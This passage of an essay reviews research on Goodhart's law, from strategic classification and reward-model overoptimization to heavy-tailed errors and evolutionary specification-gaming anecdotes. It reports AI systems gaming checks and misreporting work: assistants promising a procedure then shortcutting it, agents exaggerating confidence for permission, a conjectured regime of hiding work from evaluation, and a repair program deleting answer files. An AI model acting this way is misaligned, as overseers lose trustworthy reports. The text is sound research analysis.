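The paper also has no name for what Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder does. When he rushes the job to be punctual, he takes time away from care, which the owner values and the bonus ignores. Manheim and Garrabrant did consider goals with a cause that the metric misses, but only as a source of error when a regulator selects. Their cobra effects involve extra causes of the metric, but the builder isn't exploiting an overlooked cause of punctuality. Shifting effort between tasks, which is probably the main concern in the economics of incentives, fits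 neither case neatly.

### A price on every change

Computer scientists had a closer counterpart to adversarial Goodhart two years before Garrabrant's post. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from Goodhart's law and the finding that children with more books at home do better at school. If a school used the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody read, and the number would no longer be a useful guide for admissions.

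They modelled this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting applicants. Contestant sees the rule and can change an applicant's features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Jury chooses the rule that will most accurately classify applicants by their original features once Contestant has responded. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits first and the other makes its best reply.

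Suppose a book costs 0.02 units and the school wants children whose homes had more than 150 books to begin with. If it requires 150 books, every family that started with more than 50 will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 250, only families that started with more than 150 will do so. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, although some families have to buy nearly 100 useless books.

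Hardt and his colleagues proved that when costs have a structure like this, an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule from examples. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extended the hardness result to rules that are only locally optimal. Hardt and his colleagues also tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

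Raising the bar works elsewhere too. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) considered an AI agent that reports how likely its plan is to succeed. The agent is scored for accuracy, but the report also determines whether it gets permission to act, so it has a reason to exaggerate. The overseer can set the bar at the report where the score a borderline agent would lose by exaggerating exactly equals the value of permission. Agents still exaggerate, but the overseer approves the same ones as if every report were honest, provided that permission isn't so valuable that any agent would exaggerate to get it.

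Garrabrant offered much less on remedies. He wrote that avoiding adversarial Goodhart is very difficult in theory and that "we understand very little" about how to do it. He suggested keeping the proxy secret, though he didn't expect this to work against a superintelligent opponent. Hardt and his colleagues had already argued that secrecy isn't a robust solution even against ordinary people, who may hear about the rule or work it out from past decisions. Garrabrant also suggested choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it so hard that opponents have no room to interfere, but he stressed that this was just the plan he had and not a good one.

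The original strategic classification model assumes that changing an applicant's features never changes the true outcome, as *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) pointed out. Under this assumption, a child who reads the new books is no better off than one who leaves them in the attic. Miller, Milli and Hardt had already addressed this limitation in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) by combining the game with Pearl's causal diagrams. They called a response *improvement* if it raises the true quality and *gaming* if it raises only the prediction. Suppose a software company hires people who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the applicants' response is improvement, but if good engineers just happen to contribute more, it is gaming. They proved that designing a rule that rewards improvement requires solving a causal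 inference problem.

They also showed that the arrows aren't enough to predict what will happen. Suppose that practice improves a child's understanding and that understanding improves spelling, but the school rewards only spelling. The child might then just drill the word list. But if practice makes spellings easier to learn, the easiest way to a better score includes more practice, so understanding improves as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom had described the same complementarity between tasks. The taxonomy's definition of causal Goodhart includes the arrows but not how much effort each task takes. We can use it to see that a reward for spelling might fail, but not to identify the schools where the reward would work.

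### Is "adversarial" a fourth mechanism?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argued that this variant is too broad to be of much use. It also objected that the variant refers to agents while the others are mostly statistical, which makes it hard to show that the four don't overlap or leave anything out. The post more or less dropped this second objection because no single formalism seems to capture Goodhart's law.

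The post suggested splitting the category into rewards whose maximum is in the wrong place and rewards that mislead people on the way to the right maximum. One of its examples was a tax of 10% on incomes up to a threshold and 15% on the entire income of anyone who earns more. With a threshold of $50,000, someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, but someone who earns $51,000 keeps only $43,350. The post also raised the question of whether an agent that deceives its principal about its own results belongs in the same group as the Fannie Mae executives who inflated earnings to collect bonuses.

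Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had been open about this variant being less clear than the others, and that he had tried to do better in the multiparty paper, with less success than he had hoped. That paper sorts failures among several agents into five kinds:

- *Accidental steering*: several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them didn't anticipate. Two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.
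- *Coordination failure*: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when scientists spend so much time competing for grants that less research gets done.
- *Adversarial optimization*: one agent exploits flaws in another's model. This includes the "Campbell's law" case.
- *Input spoofing and filtering*: someone feeds the victim false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence.
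- *Goal co-option*: an opponent takes control of the system that the victim runs on.

The list is more specific than the label "adversarial", and the failures under its first two headings don't require an adversary. Manheim acknowledged that game-theoretic versions would need more complex specifications than his models had, but he didn't supply them.

His reply singled out the paper's point that every failure among several agents is really a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This answers the complaint about mixed definitions, but it also weakens the case for a fourth category. If other agents do their damage through regressional, extremal or causal failures, then "adversarial" describes who set off the mechanism rather than a fourth mechanism. Drilling the word list breaks the link between spelling and understanding in the same way whether a head teacher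 orders it out of ignorance or a teacher does it for a bonus. Who set it off still matters, because the head teacher needs better information and the teacher needs a different contract. A table with mechanisms down the side and the agents responsible along the top would have shown this better than a list of four.

### Whether Goodhart meant this variant

Garrabrant called adversarial Goodhart the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. Manheim, commenting on Garrabrant's post, thought it was the only one of the four variants that Goodhart may have intended.

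The events in Britain don't fit the adversarial variant very well. The commercial banks had their own goals, but once the lending caps had gone, they would probably have bid for deposits even if nobody at the Bank of England had been watching the money stock. The authorities' actions changed the relation between money, incomes and interest rates, which is closer to the causal variant.

The adversarial reading suits Goodhart's later work better, because he put strategic agents at the centre when he formalized his law. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) modelled people who manipulate the inputs to a prediction formula at a known cost. For some kinds of cost, they found a way to make predictions that manipulation can't spoil. The forecaster judges each candidate formula on the data as people would have manipulated them in response to that formula.

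### Selection, intervention and control

The taxonomy as a whole has a better claim to novelty than either of these two variants. Before 2017, statisticians had studied people who choose by a noisy score and face no opponent, while economists had mostly studied agents who respond to rewards. Garrabrant brought the two together and gave a test for telling some of the failures apart. If a ministry's top-scoring schools disappointed, someone who had read only Holmstrom and Milgrom would look for a badly designed incentive, and someone who had read only Smith and Winkler would attribute the result to luck. A ministry using the taxonomy would at least check for both.

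The distinction between selection and intervention is central to that claim. Haavelmo had drawn it long before, but not to classify the ways proxies fail, and neither the economists' models nor the typologies of gaming had used it for that purpose. The distinction isn't always clear, though. If a ministry closes the lowest-scoring tenth of schools once, without warning, it has only selected. If it plans to do so every year, schools will start preparing for the next round, and the same rule will change how they teach. Strategic classification starts from this second case, in which people can anticipate the selection rule.

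Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, drew a related distinction between two kinds of optimization. A selection process, such as a computer search through possible designs, can try many options, and only the final choice counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets a single path through the world, so each decision along the way affects the result. The two often occur together, as when a chess program controls one real game by searching through many imagined moves. Demski had no precise formal statement of the distinction and admitted to being somewhat confused about it. It also doesn't match Garrabrant's exactly, since a teacher who alters a single mark has intervened without steering anything over time. But it helps to explain when causal failures are most serious, because, as Manheim later argued, a controller usually can't reset the world after breaking a relation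 it depends on.

The ministry could use the taxonomy to trace its disappointing results to test drilling, but not to work out whether to halve the bonus or abolish it. The taxonomy's formal models contain no equilibrium, so they don't predict where people will end up once both sides have responded. They also lack a cost of effort, which is needed to predict how much gaming a given reward will produce, and a measure of welfare, which is needed to compare a flawed reward with no reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom included all three in 1991, so the ministry would have to go back to the economists for an answer. Manheim and Garrabrant set out to categorize failures, not to design contracts, so it would be harsh to call these omissions mistakes.

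## Whether later theory used the four variants

Theorists could have filled these gaps after 2018 by adding costs, equilibria or probability distributions to the four variants. A team at OpenAI used all four to interpret an experiment, and two other researchers took a central assumption from the regressional variant. But several formal papers on Goodhart's law mention the taxonomy in a sentence or two and then build on something else. Another, which starts from the multitask model, doesn't cite it.

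A paper uses a variant if its assumptions, model or predictions would have been different without that variant. By this standard, citing the taxonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it.

### An experiment with a stand-in for human judgement

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict these preferences, and then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. The reward model's score is the proxy, M. The goal, G, is what people would really prefer, which takes a lot of work to measure because somebody has to read the answers.

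Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a large reward model. They used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, to define G. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

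They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest M. In reinforcement learning, they change the language model itself. They measured the optimization pressure, d, as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The gold score followed two simple curves:

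best-of-n sampling: G = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G = d × (α − β log d)

α and β are constants that Gao and his colleagues fitted to the data. Roughly, α sets how much G gains from optimization and β sets how quickly the gain disappears. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling, G peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers, and falls back to zero when d is 4, which would take about 24 million. M rises throughout.

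Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both improved gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization but didn't exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one. In this experiment, the penalty developers often add for moving too far from the original model had about the same effect on G as stopping early.

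### What each variant was supposed to explain

Independent, normally distributed noise alone would never make the expected G fall as M rises. G did fall in the experiment, so Gao and his colleagues concluded that either the noise was not independent and normally distributed or something besides regressional Goodhart contributed. They attributed the initial gap between the slopes of M and G, which depends on α, to the regressional variant.

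"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the later decline, and so the β term, to the extremal variant. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better. Optimization then produces answers so long that added length no longer improves them. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller β because they are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

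Their example of the causal variant was also answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better only because informative answers are longer, in which case lengthening an answer wouldn't improve it. They expected this to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. They didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. They were judging models of the GPT-3 generation, so we can infer little from this about the far more capable models of 2026.

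The labels came with a prediction about remedies. Suppose developers collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model k times during reinforcement learning. If each round follows the same curve and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by:

βd × log k

Retraining should therefore reduce the extremal part of the problem but not the regressional part. This would be useful for a developer to know, and Garrabrant had hoped to match remedies to variants in this way. But the prediction comes from the curve, and the variants are only names for its two terms. Gao and his colleagues found the curves by trying out formulas, then assigned variants to the terms. They didn't run an experiment that separated noise from extrapolation, and they left testing repeated retraining to others.

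They also departed from the taxonomy on the causal variant, which they treated as a generalization of the regressional one. Under Garrabrant's diagnostic, best-of-n sampling can't produce causal Goodhart because it only picks among answers the model has already written. A long answer among these is probably more informative than a short one, but reinforcement learning can teach the model to pad its answers. Comparing the two methods could therefore have served as a rough test for causal failure. The gap between M and G did start out larger under reinforcement learning, as expected from causal failure, but G also reached a higher peak, which causal failure doesn't explain as easily. The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence, but the taxonomy's test would have been a reason to make it.

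### When the error has a heavy tail

The fall in G in the experiment was harder to explain than the extremal label suggests. The explanation depends partly on how often very large errors occur.

If the heights of two people add up to 4 metres, both are probably about 2 metres tall, but if their fortunes add up to $10 billion, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. This is because height has a *light-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values become rare very quickly, while wealth has a *heavy-tailed* one. Similarly, when M is the sum of G and an error, an option with a very high M usually owes it to both G and the error if the error is light-tailed, but may owe it almost entirely to the error if the error is heavy-tailed.

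Suppose half the schools in a league table are good (G = 1) and half are not (G = 0), and each school's score adds an error that has nothing to do with its quality. In the light-tailed case, the error is the size of a normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 1. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance of an error larger than x is 1/(1 + x)³. A parent considers only schools that score above some cutoff:

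| Cutoff for M | Share of good schools, light-tailed error | Share of good schools, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 89% |
| 2 | 87% | 77% |
| 4 | 98% | 66% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 58% |

With heavy-tailed errors, a little selection is very useful, but strict selection is hardly better than picking a school at random. With a cutoff of 99, only 51% of the selected schools are good. Among schools that score above 9, the good ones have a slightly lower average score than the bad ones (13.5 compared with 14). This is because a bad school needs a larger error to pass the cutoff, and a school that needs a larger heavy-tailed error also tends to overshoot the cutoff by more.

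El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved results of this kind for several distributions. When G has an upper limit and the error follows a power law (a common type of heavy tail), the average G of the selected options rises at first as selection gets stricter, then falls back to what it would be without selection. By their rule of thumb for power-law errors, even a correlation of 0.99 between M and G is too low to justify selecting fewer than the top 14% of options, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of about 0.99995.

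El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. The proxy underestimated how addictive the content was, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the best scored 56,539 on the goal, while the one with the highest proxy value scored only 986. They acknowledged that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it does illustrate how picking the algorithm with the highest proxy value can give a very poor result even when the proxy correlates well with the goal.

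### A theorem that began as regressional Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the penalty that developers use to keep a chatbot close to its original model. It proves that if the reward's error is heavy-tailed, a model can stay arbitrarily close to the original and earn an arbitrarily high average reward without being any more useful.

A model can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by very rarely giving a hugely overrated answer. Suppose again that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/(1 + x)³, so that about one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A model that gives such an answer once in every thousand attempts raises its average reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. A model that gives an answer with an error above a million once in 100,000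 attempts raises its average reward by about 15, with a divergence of 0.0003. The penalty therefore falls even as the reward gained from errors rises. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them, and Kwa and colleagues thought that ordinary training would more likely produce a different model.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of G, and G has no upper limit, weakening the penalty far enough makes the model as useful as one likes.

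This work came out of the taxonomy but doesn't cite it. In May 2023, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa published an earlier version as a forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, in which they cited Garrabrant and said they were writing about the regressional case. They gave the proofs in a follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. In a comment on the first post, one of them explained that wanting to study regressional Goodhart had "naturally led us to the independence assumption", which several of the paper's theorems rely on. By 2024, the variant appeared only in a reference to the "Regressional Goodhart Identity", a formula from Gao and his colleagues' paper. A citation count would therefore miss one of the clearest cases of a variant shaping a piece of mathematics.

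It is less clear whether the taxonomy shaped the mathematics well. Gao commented on the post that catastrophe seemed much more likely to come from errors that depend on G than from independent, heavy-tailed ones. Another reader pointed out that people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in unfamiliar situations. For example, smiling human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with more mannequins than humans. Independent noise is a poor model of that problem. The author replied that extremal Goodhart was probably more important overall, but that other researchers had already formalized it, and it was more interesting to show that things could go wrong even when error and goal were independent. The follow-up showed that the harm in that case is limited, because selection by M can't bring the expected G below its starting average.

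The evidence has since favoured the critics. Kwa and his colleagues tested two openly available reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards, but a model that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 in reward, for a KL divergence of 13. Under their theory, optimization should keep improving G when tails are light and errors are independent of G, yet Gao and his colleagues had watched G fall. Kwa and his colleagues thought the errors most likely depend on G, perhaps because the features that wrongly raise an answer's reward also make the answer worse. They allowed for other explanations, such as heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models or extreme rewards that their search had missed. Whichever explanation is right, the KL penalty alone can't explain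 why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

### Strong, weak and benign outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence and sorted the possible outcomes as M gets very high:

- *No Goodhart*: M remains correlated with G among the options that pass the cutoff, and G approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: that correlation disappears, but G still approaches its maximum.
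- *Weak*: the expected value of G stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: G falls towards its minimum.

(El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for a negative correlation between M and G among the top options. The schools with heavy-tailed errors are a strong case by that definition but only a weak one by the newer definition, because half of the top schools are still good.)

If G and the error are both normally distributed and G varies more than the error, the outcome is benign, whether or not they are independent. Dependence matters much more when the error is heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors occur mostly where G is small, so selecting for M drives G towards zero. In this case a lighter tail makes things worse, which is the opposite of what someone who knew only that heavy tails are dangerous would expect. At a cutoff of 10, G is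 about 0.01 if the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², and about 0.001 if it falls as 1/x³.

Majka and El-Mhamdi credited Manheim and Garrabrant with separating different cases of Goodhart's law, "while not fully formalising the problem". That seems fair. The 2018 paper's equation for the regressional variant, M = G + noise, is essentially the one these later papers start from. But Manheim and Garrabrant didn't specify how the noise is distributed or whether it depends on G, which largely determines whether optimization helps, stops helping or does harm. Because the four variants sort failures by cause and the newer scheme sorts them by outcome, a regressional failure can be benign or weak, depending on the tail of the noise distribution. Garrabrant's advice to keep choosing the highest M is good if the failure is benign but could be nearly useless if it is weak.

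### Proxies that can't be hacked, and proxies that hit a wall

Other theorists looked for conditions under which a proxy is safe to optimize. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a proxy M *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the goal G, meaning that no way of behaving scores higher than another on M but lower on G.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. To raise its score, the robot must clean at least one more rewarded room, and the only room it can neglect in exchange is the kitchen, so the owner is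 never worse off.

This safety disappears if the robot can behave randomly. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first scores higher on M (1 against 0.9), but the second scores higher on G (1.9 against 1). Skalse and colleagues proved that if every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help. If there are only finitely many policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the goal in some way always exists, apart from trivial cases.

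They admitted that their definition was probably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some strange behaviour would score badly on it and do enormous good, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident. A hackable proxy can also be harmless in practice if training never reaches the behaviour that exploits it, so the theorem rules out a guarantee of safety without predicting failure.

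Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when optimizing a proxy M makes G rise and then fall. They described each policy as a point in space, according to how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. M and G each have an arrow pointing in the direction that improves them fastest. Training moves the policy in the direction of M's arrow until it hits a side of the shape. The policy then has to move along that side in whichever direction still raises M, even though this may lower G.

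For example, suppose a teacher has four hours to fill. An hour of reading adds 1 unit of learning (G) and an hour of test practice adds 0.25, but the proxy counts only practice. The teacher starts with two hours of reading and two free hours, so G is 2. Filling the free hours with practice raises G to 2.5. Any more practice has to replace reading, and G falls to 1 once all four hours are practice. The proxy was equally bad throughout, but pursuing it reduced learning only after the free time ran out.

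Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of rewards at random and mixed them to produce proxies at different distances from the goal. G rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on which worlds and rewards they sampled, so it isn't an estimate of how often real projects fail. They also found that if developers know the largest possible angle between the two arrows, they can prevent the decline by stopping training when performance on some goal within that angle would begin to fall. This prevented every decline in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

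Both papers cite the taxonomy only as background, and neither needed it. Skalse and colleagues mention it once as a list of four mechanisms and once among criticisms of metrics, and Karwowski and colleagues give it one clause. Skalse's definition doesn't depend on why M and G rank two policies differently. One could call the teacher's full timetable a case of extremal Goodhart, since the relation between M and G changes beyond a certain point, but the label doesn't help anyone find that point. Baker's economic model is closer to Karwowski's work, because both compare a measure and a goal by the angle between two arrows. Karwowski and colleagues don't cite Baker, so the two fields seem to have found this useful idea separately.

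### Theories that start from economics

Economists and some computer scientists began instead with people who respond to a measure. Hennessy and Goodhart, for example, model people who manipulate the inputs to a prediction formula. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe this model as an attempt to make machine learning robust to the Lucas critique, which places it in a tradition forty years older than the taxonomy.

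Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) added differences in how easily people can game a measure. Some pupils would do well on a test without preparation, while others have parents who can pay for coaching. When little depends on the test, scores mainly reflect ability. As the stakes rise, they reflect coaching more and ability less. Optimization pressure can therefore make a measure less informative even if everybody's score goes up. The adversarial variant allows for opponents with their own goals, but its equations don't include differences in how easily they can game the measure.

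Wang and Huang made the most ambitious claim for the economic approach, that reward hacking is an unavoidable equilibrium and not a bug that engineers could fix. They started from four assumptions that they thought no alignment researcher should deny: the quality of an AI agent's work has several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity; the evaluation reports fewer dimensions than there are; the agent responds to the evaluation; and the agent has finite resources. They concluded that any optimized agent will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out.

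The four assumptions aren't enough for this conclusion. Suppose a designer values accuracy and clarity equally, and the evaluation reports only their sum. This reduces two dimensions to one, as the second assumption requires, but an agent that maximizes the sum does exactly what the designer wants. Wang and Huang anticipated the objection that a single overall score could cover everything, and replied that such a score leaves the agent uncontrolled in every other direction. But this does no harm if the designer doesn't care about the other directions. The conclusion depends on whether the score and the goal point the same way, which is Baker's test, and the number of dimensions doesn't determine that.

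The distortion actually comes from a further assumption about what the agent cares about. In the model, the evaluation covers some dimensions and ignores the rest, and the agent gives them these weights:

covered dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

ignored dimension: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the designer's weight, r is the evaluation's weight, and λ is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Every covered dimension gets extra weight, so it follows almost immediately that the agent neglects the others. It is reasonable to describe many evaluations as covering only some dimensions, since nobody knows how to write a score that includes everything a designer wants. But this is an empirical claim about the evaluations people build, and it could be false in a particular case.

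Wang and Huang also argued that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools, because the number of quality dimensions grows faster than anyone's ability to check them. But in their own model, the loss can shrink as dimensions are added. Suppose the quality of each dimension is twice the square root of the effort spent on it, all weights are 1, λ is 0.5 and the evaluation covers a single dimension. With two dimensions in total, the agent's work is worth about 5% less than it could be, but with 100 the loss is only 0.5%, because the agent still favours the covered dimension but divides the rest of its effort among the other 99 just as the designer would. If λ is 0.9, the loss is much larger but still falls, from 42% with ten dimensions to about 4% with 1,000.

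Their *distortion index* is the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's weight, and it doesn't depend on these claims of inevitability. Developers could estimate a reward model's weights and use the index to rank the qualities an agent is likely to favour before release. For instance, if the people who rated the training answers couldn't tell pleasant errors from unwelcome truths, flattery would rank high. The four variants don't include a comparable calculation.

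Wang and Huang then separated a "Goodhart regime", in which the agent shifts its effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers, from a "Campbell regime", in which it also spends effort on making its work harder to evaluate. They conjectured that an agent will switch to the Campbell regime once it is capable enough, because ordinary work brings diminishing returns, and that greater capability could then leave the designer worse off. They said they hadn't proved this.

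The regimes' names don't match the history very well. Goodhart wrote about a correlation that collapsed, not about effort moving between tasks, and Campbell's employment officers, who rushed their interviews, would belong in the Goodhart regime. Wang and Huang don't cite Goodhart, Campbell or the taxonomy. Yet their distinction is close to the one Gao and his colleagues drew between adversarial Goodhart and the failures they expected to see. The economic model led to a similar idea, apparently without using the four variants.

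### A citation from 2026

Shin (2026) cites the taxonomy in *The Compliance Gap*, a study of AI assistants that agree to follow a procedure and then don't. In the main example, a user asks an assistant to open fifty files one at a time. The assistant promises to, then processes them all with a single command. Under default instructions, six models followed the procedure in none of 60 sessions. Removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised compliance to about 75%.

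Shin blamed this partly on training that rewards what a model writes without observing what it does, and labelled it a case of regressional Goodhart. The label doesn't fit, because measuring the text more carefully would reduce noise but wouldn't reveal whether the assistant had opened the files. This is much closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, whose employer can check the finishing date but not the care he takes. Shin's proposed remedy, to record the assistant's actions and compare them with its promises, suits this second diagnosis. Shin's argument would be the same without the word "regressional".

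## How evolutionary computation collected its cases

For decades, researchers who evolve computer programs had seen scores reward the wrong thing, and they mostly treated these cases as funny stories. In 2018 a group of them collected the best ones.

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search modelled on animal breeding. It starts with a population of candidates, such as programs that control a legged robot. A fitness function gives each candidate a score, perhaps the distance the robot walks before it falls over. The algorithm copies the candidates that score best, makes small random changes to the copies, scores the new population and repeats this for many generations. The fitness score is the proxy, M. The goal, G, is what the researcher wanted, such as a gait that a real robot could use. Because only M affects which candidates reproduce, the algorithm keeps anything that scores well,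 including designs no engineer would have considered.

### A call to the mailing lists

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected first-hand accounts from researchers who had run the experiments. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic led the project, and traced the idea to a suggestion Elizabeth Ostrowski had made more than a decade earlier in the Digital Evolution lab at Michigan State University. Until then, researchers had told these stories in their labs, at conferences and as comic relief during talks. The stories rarely fitted into a scientific paper, because a researcher whose experiment had gone wrong would usually fix the problem, run it again and write up only the result that worked.

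The organizers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists and received more than 90. They chose 27 for the first version, covering the work of over 50 researchers, and called it a "greatest hits" collection. The last preprint, from November 2019, has 32 anecdotes. The journal version, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), lists 53 authors.

This method made the stories more reliable, but we can't use it to estimate how often fitness functions fail, because contributors chose what to send and the organizers picked their favorites. Lehman and colleagues hadn't counted cases, but they were in a good position to judge, and they thought the most common surprise in digital evolution was probably that researchers had selected for something other than what they intended.

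One of their motives was to persuade biologists, many of whom dismissed digital evolution as "only a simulation", that it could be as inventive as natural evolution. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) recalled that "one main inspiration" had been the number of illuminating and funny anecdotes about reward hacking in the field. He was by then writing about AI safety, which may have affected what he emphasized. But the two motives are compatible, and neither depended on a theory of why proxies fail.

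### Four rough categories

The organizers found that the anecdotes "roughly clustered" into four categories when they reviewed them:

- *Selection gone wild*: the fitness function rewards something different from what the researcher meant to ask for.
- *Unintended debugging*: candidates score well because of a bug in the software or hardware. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' model had failed to rule out.
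- *Exceeded expectations*: the algorithm produces a legitimate solution that the researchers thought impossible or hadn't considered. One team searched for the fastest way a six-legged robot could walk with each possible combination of foot use, including one in which no foot ever touched the ground. They assumed that this one had no solution, but the algorithm produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.
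- *Convergence with biology*: digital organisms come to resemble living ones. In Tom Ray's system Tierra, where programs copied themselves and competed for computer time, some evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying code.

Only the first two categories are about objectives or simulations that went wrong. They account for ten of the 25 story headings in the first version, so most of the collection isn't about specification gaming.

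The two categories differ in where the fault lies. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the early 1990s, encountered both. When he rewarded speed on land, some creatures simply fell over. They obeyed the simulated laws of physics and did move fast, so the fault was in what he rewarded. When he rewarded swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that errors built up in the simulator's calculations and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Here the measure was reasonable but the simulated physics was wrong. Sims had to change how he rewarded movement in the first case and repair the simulator in the second, so the distinction is useful to someone trying to fix an experiment. It differs from Garrabrant's, which concerns how the proxy and the goal diverge.

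### Creatures that fell instead of walking

Sims built his creatures from connected blocks, with a simple neural network to move the joints. Both the bodies and the networks could evolve. His fitness function for movement on land was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and he hoped for legs or a snake-like crawl. Instead the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over at the start of the test. Some turned somersaults, which kept them moving a little longer.

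Height raised scores because a taller creature moves farther when it falls. In a rough calculation, if a uniform tower ten metres tall topples without slipping, its centre moves five metres sideways, an average of half a metre per second over ten seconds. A tower twice as tall would score twice as much. Growing taller is also a much simpler change than evolving legs and the coordination to use them. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he began to score its movement, so that a tower would already have fallen.

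Peter Krcah later had a similar problem evolving creatures that jumped. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some did well by being towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold, but the creatures still weren't jumping. They had a few heavy blocks at the top of a long thin pole, and when they kicked off and fell head first, the foot of the pole swung up into the air. The second measure was a sensible response to the first failure, but it also rewarded tall bodies.

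### A repair program that deleted the answers

GenProg uses evolution to fix bugs in other programs. A user writes tests, and each candidate repair's fitness score is the number of tests it passes. The user wants a program that works, including on inputs that nobody has tested.

MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains no numbers out of order. The people writing the tests hadn't thought to check that the program kept its input, because a human programmer would have known that it should. A test that every input number also appears in the output would have ruled this solution out.

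In other experiments, the fitness function compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and because the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare, the other programs got perfect scores too. In a third project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that used none because they slept forever.

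The researchers responded by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions, and eventually got working repairs. Lehman and colleagues described their categories as rough. They put all three stories under "selection gone wild", though a scoring program that gives full marks when the answers are missing also has a bug.

### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria's case involved digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and compete for space. It had no explicit fitness function, but faster copiers left more descendants, so replication rate served as the fitness score. An organism could replicate faster by performing certain computational tasks.

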